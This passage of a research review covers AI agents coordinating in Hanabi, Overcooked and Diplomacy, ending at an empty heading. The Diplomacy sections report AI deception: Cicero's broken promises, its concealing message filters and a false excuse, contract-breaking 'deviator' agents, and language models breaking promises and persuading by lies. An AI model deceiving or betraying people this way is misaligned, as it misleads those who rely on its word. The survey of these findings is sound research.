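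In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 language models in teams of two to five. The best averaged about 15 to 18 points, compared with roughly 18 to 23 for experienced people. The models' scores are higher than they would be on the AH2AC2 leaderboard, because teams kept their points after losing their last life. Mixing models caused fewer problems than mixing agents trained by self-play. When one Grok-3-mini joined a team of o4-minis, the team's score was between those of the two unmixed teams.

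Newer models do much better when they write a program to play the game instead of choosing each move themselves. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 up to two hours to write and revise a program. The models could test the program only with copies of itself. Some runs also received a written description of the basic H-Group conventions. Chirra and colleagues paired the programs with the AH2AC2 proxies and with Will-Hanabi, a bot that players wrote to follow these conventions.

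They compared the programs with several trained networks, including one based on a simple change to self-play described in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025). The change rewards agents for keeping their moves fairly random during training, which discourages them from settling on an arbitrary convention.

| Two-player agent | Self-play | Cross-play between runs | With AH2AC2 proxies | With Will-Hanabi |
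|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 24.5 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 4.0 |
| Self-play with extra randomness | 24.5 | 24.4 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.1 | 23.8 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| Program by Fable 5.1 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| Program by Fable 5.1, given conventions | 21.8 | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
| Network guided by Astra's program | 24.3 | 24.1 | 21.8 | 22.0 |

Extra randomness in training nearly eliminated the gap between self-play and cross-play scores, but the resulting agents did slightly worse with the human proxies than ordinary self-play agents. High cross-play scores show that an algorithm is consistent from run to run, which is weak evidence that its agents can play with people.

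The written conventions made a large difference with Will-Hanabi, which follows them exactly, but did not help Fable's program with the human proxies. This may be because the proxies learned from games played by people on the website, who combine and adapt the conventions. The best results came from a hybrid network trained by self-play with an added incentive to match the moves of a program that followed the conventions. With Will-Hanabi, it scored higher than that bot does when playing with itself (21.05).

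### Whether Hanabi requires reasoning about beliefs

Bard and colleagues argue that Hanabi makes reasoning about other players' beliefs and intentions central. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind. The finesse supports their claim, since Bob has to work out what Alice knows, what Carol will conclude and why Alice would want Carol to conclude it. Bard and colleagues also argue that people can understand the move without having agreed on it beforehand, by assuming that Alice meant to help.

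In self-play, however, a fixed code can replace this reasoning. Bard and colleagues describe HatBot, a five-player bot based on a trick from mathematical puzzles about hats. The player giving the hint works out the best action for each of the other four players and numbers it from 0 to 7, for playing or discarding one of four cards. Suppose the numbers are 2, 5, 0 and 4. Their sum is 11, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 8. There are also eight kinds of hint, a colour or a rank for any of the four players, and the bot gives the one that stands for 3. The player whose number is 5 can see the hands of the other three recipients, works out that their numbers add up to 6, and knows that only 5 would bring the remainder to 3. All four players can work out what to do from the same hint without considering why the player gave it.

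HatBot averaged 22.56. A related bot that encodes information about the cards averaged 24.89 and got a perfect score in 91.5% of its five-player games. The best learning agent that Bard and colleagues tested with five players averaged 16.80.

Memorised conventions can also help a lot with unfamiliar teammates, where Bard and colleagues expected theory of mind to matter most. Dizdarević and colleagues trained an agent to be the best possible partner for a network that imitated people. The agent averaged 19.41 with the human proxies when the imitator had learned from the public games, and 22.59 when the imitator had learned from the whole private collection, which is almost the proxies' average with each other. The second agent had in effect practised with a network very similar to its test partners, so its score reflects how well it had learned one community's habits.

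Language models may also know the conventions before they start playing. Chirra and colleagues asked four models about the basic H-Group conventions without showing them the text. The models earned 83% to 89% of the points for recalling the conventions, but only 42% to 75% for applying them to example positions, which takes some reasoning.

A model can also score poorly for reasons other than weak reasoning about beliefs. When Ramesh and colleagues made models keep track of what each player knew, instead of supplying this information in the prompt, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about 3.7 points and o3 about 1.2. This makes it useful that *LLM-Hanabi* (2025) grades models' statements about the reasoning behind hints separately from their game scores, and then checks whether the two are correlated. A correlation would not prove that better reasoning about beliefs causes better play, since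 a stronger model may be better at both.

The claim therefore holds for one way of playing Hanabi well, which is how people play with strangers, but a high score alone is not evidence of theory of mind. A better test would use partners whose conventions an agent could not have learned in training. Will-Hanabi and the human proxies both draw on a published set of conventions, which an agent could have learned.

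### What Hanabi leaves untrained

Hanabi rewards players for choosing hints that a particular partner will find informative and for interpreting that partner's moves charitably. If a hint seems pointless, it is usually best to assume that the partner has seen something the listener has not.

The shared score makes this trust safe. If Alice wanted the team to lose, she could tell Carol about the red 2 when Bob did not have the red 1. Bob might play his newest card, believing it was the red 1, and Carol might then play her 2, so the team could lose two of its three lives. Agents trained only with partners who want to win have no reason to learn to suspect such a hint. They also never have to choose between a true hint and a false one, because the rules allow only true hints.

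Since the players share every point, they have nothing to bargain over and none can gain from another's loss. An agent never has to turn down an unfair offer, respond to a broken promise or protect itself from a partner who takes advantage of its help. Researchers also cannot tell from its play whether it would help others when doing so left it worse off, because a selfish agent and a generous one would play Hanabi the same way.

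The ability to model others' beliefs can be used to help or harm them, and Ramesh and colleagues call it "a double-edged sword". Playing Hanabi can improve this ability, but it gives agents no practice in deciding when to use it for or against someone whose interests differ from their own.

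## Overcooked and adapting to an unfamiliar partner

In Overcooked, a cooking video game, both players see the whole kitchen, and the challenge is to work around each other rather than to share hidden information, as in Hanabi. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, turned the game into a test of how well AI agents work with people. Their version, Overcooked-AI, is now a standard benchmark for zero-shot coordination. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, report that over 700 papers use Overcooked for this purpose.

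### Two cooks in a corridor

Two cooks move around a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and carry it to the serving counter. Each soup earns both cooks 20 points, whoever did the work.

Carroll and colleagues designed five kitchens. The Cramped Room is so small that the cooks easily bump into each other. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook is better placed for some jobs than for others. In Forced Coordination, a counter separates the cooks, and neither can make a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, the cooks can walk around a long counter, but passing onions across it is faster. The Coordination Ring is a loop in which cooks who walk in opposite directions block each other.

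Suppose an agent trains in a loop one cell wide, with only a copy of itself as a partner. Both cooks happen to settle on walking clockwise. Anticlockwise would have worked just as well, but once both walk clockwise, neither can gain by turning round. The cook in front always moves on, so the agent learns to keep walking and never practises stepping back.

A person carrying an onion anticlockwise then meets the agent head-on. The agent keeps trying to walk forward, and neither can pass until the person turns round. If the pair could normally deliver a soup every 25 steps, they would earn 320 points in a 400-step game. A 15-step standoff before every soup would reduce that to 200. If the person gives up after two standoffs and walks clockwise from then on, the pair would earn 280, so the score would mostly recover even though the agent had learned nothing.

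### Training with a model of human play

Carroll and colleagues recorded people playing about 16 games together in each kitchen. They used these games for behaviour cloning, which trains a network to predict what a person would do in each situation. They then trained an agent with the resulting network as its partner, and compared it with a self-play agent and with agents trained together in a group of three.

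The imitation person was sometimes too helpful. In most kitchens, agents that trained with it from the start let it earn the points alone and never learned to cook well. In those kitchens, Carroll and colleagues therefore started the agents in self-play and brought in the imitation person gradually.

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online. Each person played with one type of agent in all five kitchens, for 400 steps per game. Teams with the human-model agent scored highest in three kitchens and about as high as the best alternative in the other two. Across all the kitchens, the agent did significantly better than both alternatives, and in some cases its teams outscored pairs of people. However, the researchers left 41 games out of the analysis, including some in which people mostly watched the agent or got in its way. When they put the uncooperative games back in, the lead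 over self-play narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

In the Coordination Ring, the self-play agents often kept colliding with people until the people gave way. The human-model agent tended to follow the person's choice of direction when it carried onions, but kept to the shorter route when it carried a plate to a pot. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents used only one of the two pots and waited there while the person filled the other.

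The human-model agent may have done better because it had learned about people, or only because an erratic partner had led it into more varied situations. Carroll and colleagues thought the second explanation unlikely. But they suggested that an agent trained in many kitchens might need more general habits, which could make self-play work better with people.

### Varied partners and varied kitchens

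Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, replaced the human model with a varied population of artificial partners. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has two stages:

1. Train 32 agents separately in self-play, and keep three versions of each: untrained, half-trained and fully trained.
2. Train a new agent with partners drawn at random from these 96 versions, which no longer learn.

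Separate training runs produce different habits, such as walking clockwise or anticlockwise, and the three versions differ in skill. Since the partners cannot change, the new agent has to adapt to them.

Training with less skilled partners was essential. When Strouse and colleagues trained an agent only with fully trained partners, its average deliveries fell from 10.6 to 4.7 with a model that imitated a person and from 8.6 to 1.0 with an untrained partner. Increasing the training population from 32 agents to 128 made little difference.

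In a study with 114 people, human-agent teams delivered more soups with the Fictitious Co-Play agent than with agents trained through self-play, with a group of agents, or with a human model. Participants also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to each of the others. It used both pots about equally, as people do, while the other agents strongly favoured one. One participant noticed that some partners moved around them, while others "seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way".

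Training with a population of partners prepares an agent only for the kinds of behaviour those partners show. All of these partners had learned to maximise the score, but people may want something else. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and collects only tomatoes. In the paper, a Fictitious Co-Play agent ignores this preference and adds onions to the tomatoes, making the soup worthless.

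The method also prepares agents for only one kitchen at a time. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) instead trained a single agent in self-play across a stream of randomly generated kitchens. A habit such as "walk to the third cell from the left" fails when the kitchen changes, while "keep out of the other cook's way" is useful in most kitchens.

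In 100 kitchens that none of the agents had seen, Fictitious Co-Play agents scored zero with unfamiliar partners. So did agents trained with E3T, a form of self-play that makes the partner's moves partly random and trains the agent to predict them. The agents trained across kitchens could still work together. Extra training in one kitchen improved their results there but worsened them in new kitchens.

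Jha and colleagues also had 80 people play in the Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. The cross-kitchen agent had not trained in either kitchen, but its teams outscored those with Fictitious Co-Play agents trained there. E3T, which had also trained in these kitchens, scored higher still. But people rated the cross-kitchen agent as more adaptable and less frustrating, and it collided with them least often.

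These results support Carroll and colleagues' suggestion that broader experience can make self-play work better with people. But training in varied kitchens does not remove every private convention. Zhang and colleagues tested Jha's method in a small game in which two agents had to meet at either of two goals. Moving the goals around does not settle which one the agents should choose. With new partners and new goal positions, agents trained with this method scored about half as much as agents that had also trained with varied partners.

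Zhang and colleagues' own method combines both kinds of variety. It also trains the agent to predict what the kitchen will look like next, which requires anticipating the partner's move. In a study with 73 people, teams with this agent outscored teams with any of five other agents, including those trained with Fictitious Co-Play and Jha's method. The agent's behaviour also depended on its partner's skill. In one situation in the Coordination Ring, it put an onion in the nearest pot if its partner was well trained, since the partner would probably add another. If its partner was poorly trained, it walked to a pot that needed only one more onion, so that at least one soup would start cooking.

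### How much the original kitchens demand

An agent may cope with unfamiliar partners without reasoning much about them. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten self-play agents in each original kitchen and paired them with each other. They then trained a second group, also in self-play, but started its practice games from situations that had arisen when different agents played together.

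| Kitchen | Self-play score | Cross-play score | Cross-play score with varied starting situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 140 |

In two of the kitchens, ordinary self-play agents already worked well with each other, probably because there are few good strategies to choose from. In the other three, more varied practice raised cross-play scores substantially, even though no agent trained with a different partner. Gessler and colleagues conclude that most failures in the original game come from unfamiliar situations rather than incompatible conventions. The evidence is strongest for Forced Coordination. In the Coordination Ring, the self-play score of the agents with more varied practice also rose, to 269, so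 it was still 71 points above their cross-play score.

As in Hanabi, high cross-play scores do not guarantee good play with people. Gessler and colleagues tried Carroll's published agents in the Cramped Room, the simplest kitchen. When a person left plates on several counters, the agents stood in corners or repeatedly picked up and put down the same onion.

Their other criticism is that both cooks can see everything, so neither needs to tell the other anything. *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) treats full visibility as an advantage, because any coordination difficulty then comes from the partner's behaviour. The original kitchens can therefore test whether an agent adjusts to its partner's habits, but they are a weak test of whether it understands what its partner knows.

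### Hidden recipes

OvercookedV2 limits how far each cook can see and can randomise where the cooks start. It also adds several ingredients and a recipe that only a cook standing near its display can read. Gessler and colleagues built three types of kitchen around this hidden recipe:

- In Grounded Coordination, which extends the cat-and-dog guessing game, the informed cook can give free signals, such as leaving an ingredient on a counter, or pay to press a button that shows the recipe to the other cook.
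- In Test-Time Protocol Formation, there is no button, but the cooks learn whether each delivery was correct. They can use this feedback to agree on signals during the game.
- In Demo Cook, there is neither a button nor feedback, so the informed cook has to show the recipe by starting to cook it.

Self-play agents averaged between 145 and 195 points when paired with copies of themselves. The next table shows how agents scored with partners from separate training runs, in two kitchens of each type. Scores can be negative because wrong deliveries lose points. The last two rows are from Chirra and colleagues, who had language models write programs to play the game, as they did for Hanabi.

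| Agent | Grounded, simple | Grounded, ring | Test-time, simple | Test-time, wide | Demo, simple | Demo, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | −55 | −12 | −81 | −30 | 36 | 40 |
| Self-play with varied starts | −17 | −16 | −55 | −12 | 112 | 60 |
| Other-Play | 4 | −9 | −3 | −11 | 47 | 62 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 46 | 6 | 6 | 23 | 1 | 13 |
| Program by GPT-6 Astra | 137 | 150 | 155 | 177 | 191 | 211 |
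| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 134 | 130 | 172 | 218 | 196 | 203 |

Varying the starting situations was no longer enough, except partly in the simple Demo Cook kitchen. Fictitious Co-Play also did poorly, although Gessler and colleagues note that their population was fairly small and a larger one might have helped.

The language models' programs nearly closed the gap in most of these kitchens. Some programs signalled a convention, detected when the partner did not follow it, and switched to another. Programs written by different models also worked together. Both Claude models had some knowledge of the benchmark, since they could name all six kitchens, but GPT-6 Astra could not name any. Separately written programs also worked together in two kitchens that Chirra and colleagues designed themselves.

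The models' instructions also affected how compatible their programs were with other partners. When Chirra and colleagues asked for programs that would score well with copies of themselves, the more capable models wrote programs with higher self-play scores but larger gaps between their self-play and cross-play scores. The same models wrote more compatible programs when asked to prepare for independent partners.

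Earlier models did worse at similar tasks. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) tested models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on nine coordination problems, and the programs that the models wrote independently often used incompatible strategies. When some smaller models chose moves directly, more reasoning made coordination worse, because they more often assumed a convention that their partner did not share. Chirra and colleagues' models were newer and could test and revise their programs, which seems to have been important for reliable results. Neither result shows how well such programs would cook with people, who may find different signals obvious.

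### Who does the work and who gives way

A joint score does not show how much each player contributed. Suppose a fast agent can deliver ten soups alone, while two people who share the work well deliver nine. The agent and a person who stands idle would then outscore the two people who shared the work.

In Overcooked, Carroll and colleagues' human-model agent left most of the hard work to its partner in one of the two positions in the Asymmetric Advantages layout. *Who is Helping Whom?* (2025) measured how much teammates relied on each other's actions when leading agents played with people and with human models. The teammates consistently relied on each other very little, even when their scores were high.

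An uneven division of labour can still be good teamwork. Some of Strouse and colleagues' participants liked partners who picked one job and left them the other. In a study described in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), people tended to deliver the dishes and leave the onions to the AI, with no visible effect on the score. Someone has to look at how the pair played to tell whether they specialised sensibly or one player was making up for the other.

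The score may also not show which player adapted. In Carroll and colleagues' Cramped Room, self-play agents kept to one route to the serving counter even when a person stood in the way, and people learned to move. Carroll and colleagues suspect that this is partly why self-play agents did less badly with real people than with models that imitated people, which could not learn. Like a locked steering wheel in Chicken, the agents' inflexibility made people give way, although nothing in training had rewarded the agents for this.

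Fictitious Co-Play makes the agent adapt instead, because its training partners never change. However, the agent gets no experience with partners who learn during a game, as people do. An agent can also be too accommodating. Jha and colleagues suggest that their agent may have scored below E3T partly because it went along with people's inefficient plans. Neither the score nor people's ratings are enough on their own to determine which agent is the better partner.

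Researchers can help separate these cases by measuring how the players work together, such as by counting collisions, recording who turns back, and comparing each player's contribution. *Collab-Overcooked* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lets language models talk while they cook and measures how they collaborate as well as whether they finish the dish. To find out whether an agent that contributes little is unwilling or unable to help, researchers can also replace part of the team with a fixed program. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* did this in a different task by automating one side of the agents' communication.

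### What the kitchen rewards

Overcooked rewards agents for dividing up the work, staying out of each other's way, and adjusting to a partner's habits and skill. As in Hanabi, the agents share a score, so they have no conflict of interest and no reason to deceive each other or break a promise. They therefore get no practice in dealing with a partner who might. OvercookedV2 hides the recipe from some cooks, but an informed cook still has no reason to signal the wrong one, because the mistake would lower the score they share.

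Giving way can also be a poor habit in other games. In Overcooked, it at most makes the team less efficient, and both partners share that loss. But in Chicken, the other player can exploit an agent that always swerves. An agent trained only in Overcooked has no way to learn when to stand firm.

Researchers can introduce conflict by giving the cooks different goals. *Maximal Adaptation, Minimal Guidance* (2025) gives a robot and a simulated person their own recipes, which may be identical, compatible or incompatible. When the recipes are incompatible, an ingredient one cook needs to add to a shared pot can ruin the other's soup.

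## Diplomacy, alliances and betrayal

Few players in the board game Diplomacy can advance far without allies, but only one player can win outright. Unlike the cooks in Overcooked, players therefore have reasons both to help each other and to stop helping. Researchers have written programs to play Diplomacy since the 1980s, and it has become a leading test of how AI agents handle negotiation, promises and betrayal.

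### Why alliances form and end

Diplomacy begins in 1901, and its seven players control Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. The map of Europe includes 34 supply centres. A player with more centres can keep more armies and fleets, and a player who controls 18 centres wins. Before each set of moves, the players negotiate in private, two at a time. They then submit their orders simultaneously, and the rules don't oblige anyone to keep a promise.

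Every unit is equally strong, so most attacks need help. Suppose a French army in Burgundy attacks a German army in Munich. With one army on each side, neither moves. If an Italian army in Tyrolia supports the attack, France has two against one and takes Munich. Italy gains nothing immediately, so France will probably have to offer something in return, such as support for an Italian attack next turn.

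Allies can also leave their shared border undefended and send their armies elsewhere. This makes an alliance more valuable, but an ally who attacks will meet little resistance.

Since two players cannot both hold 18 of the 34 centres, allies who want to win outright must eventually turn on each other. Most games end earlier, with a draw or at a time limit. Under one scoring system, each player then gets a share of the points proportional to the square of their number of centres, c:

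share of player i = cᵢ² / (c₁² + c₂² + … + c₇²)

Suppose two allies hold 12 and 10 centres, and three other players hold 6, 4 and 2. The allies' shares are 48% and 33%. If the leader takes two centres from the ally on the last turn, the shares become 62% and 20%, and the ally has no chance to retaliate.

### How Cicero chose its moves and messages

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) presented Cicero, an agent that Meta built to play Diplomacy and negotiate with people in English. The researchers had already found that an agent trained only through self-play could be superhuman in a two-player version but do poorly in games with several people, even when players exchanged no messages, because it had not learned what human allies expect. Self-play agents in Hanabi and Overcooked have similar trouble playing with people.

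Cicero therefore combines planning with what its developers could learn from 125,261 online games, 40,408 of which included the players' messages. During each negotiation, it goes through four steps:

1. Predict what every player will do, given the board and the conversations so far.
2. Choose its own best moves in response, and select moves for its conversation partner that the partner is likely to accept.
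3. Pass both sets of moves to a language model, which writes a message to fit them.
4. Discard the message if it is nonsensical, contradicts the plan or would lower Cicero's expected score.

Cicero updates its plan whenever it sends or receives a message, and plays the latest version at the end of the turn.

To predict other players, Cicero assumes that they want to score well but also behave roughly as people usually do. For player i, its planning algorithm looks for a policy πᵢ with a high value of

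uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ D(πᵢ‖τᵢ),

where uᵢ is the player's expected score and π₋ᵢ is what everyone else does. The policy τᵢ comes from a model that imitates people and has read the conversation. D measures how far πᵢ departs from τᵢ, and λ sets how much that matters. As a result, the predicted probability of a move is proportional to its probability under τᵢ multiplied by e^(Q/λ), where Q is the move's expected score.

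Suppose an ally has promised peace, and the imitation model predicts a 90% chance that they will keep the promise and a 10% chance that they will attack. If both moves are worth the same to the ally, the predicted chance of an attack stays at 10%. If attacking is worth 3λ more, the odds of an attack rise by a factor of e³, or about 20, and its probability becomes 69%. Cicero can therefore prepare for a betrayal without judging whether any particular message is a lie.

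The language model had to learn to write messages that match a plan. The online game records contained players' messages but not their plans, and players' final moves could be misleading because people lie and change their minds. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore trained another model to infer the planned moves from a conversation, using only situations in which a lie detector classified the player as truthful. They used this model to label every message in the collection with the inferred plans. In a test of 126 game situations, experts judged 93% of Cicero's messages consistent with its plan before filtering. The figure was 76% for a language model given neither the plan nor the board.

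Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, with five minutes for each round of negotiation. Its 82 opponents did not know that an AI was in their games. Cicero averaged 25.8% of the points, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

### Whether Cicero was honest

Cicero's developers described it as "largely honest and helpful" to the people it talked to. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy* reported that one of them, Mike Lewis, said it was "designed to never intentionally backstab" but that "sometimes it changes its mind". In an online Q&A, the account MetaAI_Official wrote that Cicero may not follow through on a plan but "does not intentionally lie in an effort to mislead opponents".

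Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, a survey that the journal *Patterns* published the following year, disputed this account. They examined transcripts of Cicero's games and found several kinds of counter-example:

- As France, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England trusted this promise, Cicero told Germany that they could attack.
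- Also as France, it agreed with England to keep a zone free of troops, but soon proposed to Germany that they attack England.
- As Austria, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia. When the human player asked why, Cicero answered that it had expected Russia to attack first.
- After a technical failure had kept it offline for ten minutes, it told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

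Park and colleagues argue that a change of mind cannot explain the North Sea case, because Cicero had planned the attack with Germany before it reassured England.

Cicero's design helps explain how it could be honest in Meta's sense and still mislead people. The moves that guided its messages came from the planning algorithm for the current turn, but from a model that imitated people for later turns. Cicero's promise to protect England against a possible invasion concerned the future, so it may have made the promise without planning either to keep or to break it.

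Earlier promises also had little influence on Cicero's own moves. It chose the move a with the highest value of uᵢ(a) + λ log τᵢ(a), where uᵢ(a) is the move's expected score, τᵢ(a) is its probability under the imitation model, and λ was only 0.003. If the imitation model gave a 90% chance of keeping a promise and 10% of attacking, the λ term favoured keeping the promise by 0.003 × log 9, or about 0.007. Cicero would therefore break the promise if attacking raised its expected score by 0.01, or one percentage point of the total score.

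The filters also made concealment more likely. If Cicero warned England of an attack, England could defend itself, so the filters tended to discard messages that revealed such plans. The system selected messages partly for their effect on Cicero's score, though no part of it searched specifically for useful lies.

Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. Their definition does not require an intention to deceive, so they and Meta disagree partly about what the word means. Cicero's story about the girlfriend was false, though it probably came from imitating human chat rather than from planning. The transcripts show that Cicero misled people, but a few selected cases cannot show how often.

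Expert players question whether skilled play involves much lying. According to Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not to Lie*, which includes comments from the professional player Andrew Goff, lying helps casual players make up for weak tactics. In high-level play, honesty is more common and more useful, because allies who trust each other can carry out more complex plans. Meta AI also published a video in which two players discuss Cicero's use of "honesty as a tactic". Goff's comments are informed but not independent, because he had worked closely with Meta's team.

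*Should I Trust You?* (2025), a study of how to detect deceptive proposals in Diplomacy, instead holds that deception is crucial to gaining centres and winning. Both views may be right, because some of the best players deceive without saying anything untrue. For example, they can let an ally believe a border is safe while moving armies towards it.

### How much Cicero's messages mattered

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) measured how often Cicero and people misled and persuaded each other. They ran 24 games with two to four people in each and Cicero in the remaining seats. The players knew they would face an AI. They marked which of their own messages were lies and which incoming messages they suspected. They also entered their intended moves before each negotiation, so the researchers could tell when a conversation had changed a player's plans.

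Cicero won 20 of the games. The players exchanged 27,665 messages, and software compared these with their moves:

| Sender and receiver | Messages flagged as broken commitments | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Person to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to person | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.57% | 7.0% |

People broke more commitments than Cicero did and were about twice as good at persuading each other as Cicero was at persuading them. The persuasion figures are more reliable than those for broken commitments. When Wongkamjan and colleagues checked a sample, only about half of the broken commitments the software had flagged were real, and it had missed 29% of the real ones.

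People marked 318 (4.3%) of their 7,395 messages as lies. They lied in about 5% of their messages to Cicero but only 2% of their messages to other people. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people expected Cicero not to hold grudges, which would make lying to it less risky.

Players were poor judges of honesty. They suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages of being lies, compared with 7.1% of other people's, although Cicero seems to have broken fewer commitments than people did. Of the 45 lies people told each other, recipients recognised only five. The impression that Cicero lied a lot is therefore weak evidence that it did.

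To test whether Cicero needed its messages, Wongkamjan and colleagues ran another 180 games in which it played all seven powers. Three copies could send messages and four could not. In some games the three used ordinary language, in others they could send only messages about game actions, and in others the researchers replaced their messages with random ones from old games.

Messages about game actions worked best, but Cicero gained only 0.2 more centres with them than with random messages (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 0.9). It gained 2.8 more centres when playing as France than as Russia, the middling power in these games. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, said in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that what Cicero says during a game is "garbage" and doesn't reflect what it is doing.

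In this experiment, Cicero gained little from talking to copies of itself, but it may have gained more from talking to people. The copies planned in the same way, so they could often predict each other without talking, while a person who receives no messages may take the silence as hostility. Still, Cicero beat people consistently while persuading them only half as often as people persuaded each other, which suggests that its main advantage was tactical.

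### Agreements between equally skilled agents

Because Cicero was so strong tactically, its games show little about how much betrayal helps a player against equally skilled opponents. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, using agents that had the same underlying skill and differed mainly in how they treated agreements.

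The agents made formal contracts for the next turn instead of talking. One protocol let two players agree not to attack each other, and another let them agree on the exact moves of all their units. The agents simulated what might happen with and without each contract, and used the Nash bargaining solution to look for deals that benefited both sides. This solution favours the deal with the highest product of the two players' gains.

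Suppose two players each have a 10% chance of winning without a deal. One contract would raise their chances to 18% and 11%, and another to 14% and 13%. The product of the players' gains is 8 × 1 = 8 for the first contract and 4 × 3 = 12 for the second. The second, more even contract is therefore better by this measure, although its total gain is smaller.

When contracts were binding, agents that could make them won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that could not. Kramár and colleagues then allowed some agents to break contracts. These "deviators" chose their best move on the assumption that their partner would keep the agreement. They won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their word.

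The researchers tried two defences. Some agents stopped making deals with any player who had broken a contract (a deviator). Others, called sanctioning agents, also tried to make the deviator lose. They chose moves to maximise Vᵢ − αVⱼ, where Vᵢ is the agent's own chance of winning, Vⱼ is the deviator's, and α is 1. Such an agent would give up two percentage points of its own chance of winning to reduce the deviator's by three. Refusing to deal with deviators greatly reduced the deviators' advantage. When most players were sanctioning agents, deviators won less often than those agents did.

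Kramár and colleagues next adjusted a deviator to do as well as possible against six sanctioning agents. It kept its contracts until the immediate gain from breaking one was high enough and the other players' ability to retaliate was low enough. The researchers tuned both thresholds over many games. The best settings produced an agent that was almost always honest:

| | Contracts for peace | Contracts for exact moves |
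|---|---|---|
| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of first betrayal | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a betrayal | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Games won after a betrayal | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| Advantage in wins over sanctioning agents | 1.7% | 1.0% |

The threat of punishment made betrayal rare and almost never beneficial. But the remaining betrayals came when they were most useful, like the delayed lie in the game with unequal prizes. A high rate of kept promises is therefore weak evidence of an honest disposition unless the test includes moments when an agent would gain from betrayal and go unpunished.

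Punishment was also not completely stable. It also hurts the agent that carries it out, so agents that keep learning might stop punishing or start breaking contracts themselves. Kramár and colleagues suggest that playing several games with the same opponents, or tracking reputations, could give agents more reason to cooperate.

### Language models without Diplomacy training

Cicero and Kramár's agents were built for Diplomacy. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) introduced a software harness that lets general language models play the full game without special training. The harness describes the board in words, lists the legal moves and passes messages between players. In the main test, each model played 20 games as France against six copies of the small model Devstral-Small. Larger models generally scored higher, with OpenAI's o3 first.

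Duffy and colleagues also tested how well models could persuade others. They set up a position in which every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey to improve these relationships in one phase of negotiation. They specified which method of persuasion it should use, and ran 20 trials per method for each model. Lies and apologies worked much better than reasoning or appeals to empathy or fairness, but lies still made the other power less hostile only 11% of the time.

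The researchers assigned the methods, so this experiment doesn't show that the models preferred to lie. All the targets were copies of one model, Mistral-Small, and other models may respond differently. An attempt succeeded if the target changed its label for Turkey, for example from "enemy" to "unfriendly", but a new label doesn't guarantee that the target would stop attacking.

Duffy and colleagues measured how often four models broke their promises while playing France in ordinary games. They had GPT-4o identify the promises and check them against the next set of orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35% and Kimi K2 broke 51%, with Qwen3 and Mistral-Small in between. The models broke 10% to 30% of their promises to stay neutral, but 66% to 76% of their promises to support another player's units.

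Duffy and colleagues see this as a sign of strategy, since neutrality usually requires little sacrifice, while supporting another player ties up a unit. But some broken promises may be mistakes. The models often wrote invalid support orders, and GPT-4o classified a failure to act as a broken promise. Comparing promises with private plans, as Shi and colleagues did in smaller games, would help distinguish betrayal from incompetence.

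Friendly relations may also hold strong models back. In games with messages, o3 stayed on good terms with other players and scored only 0.65 points more than Kimi K2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Without messages, it scored 3.1 points more. This is consistent with Duffy and colleagues' earlier suspicion that o3 was reluctant to take territory from its allies.

The instructions strongly affected how aggressively models played. Mistral-Small initially ordered 59% of its units to stay where they were. With a prompt that told it to attack and called its units "conquistadors, not castle guards", this fell to 24%. In ten games as France, a similar prompt raised Devstral-Small's wins from three to nine. The same model can look cautious or aggressive depending on the prompt, so a single set of games is a poor guide to its general disposition.

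### Training a language model to gain centres

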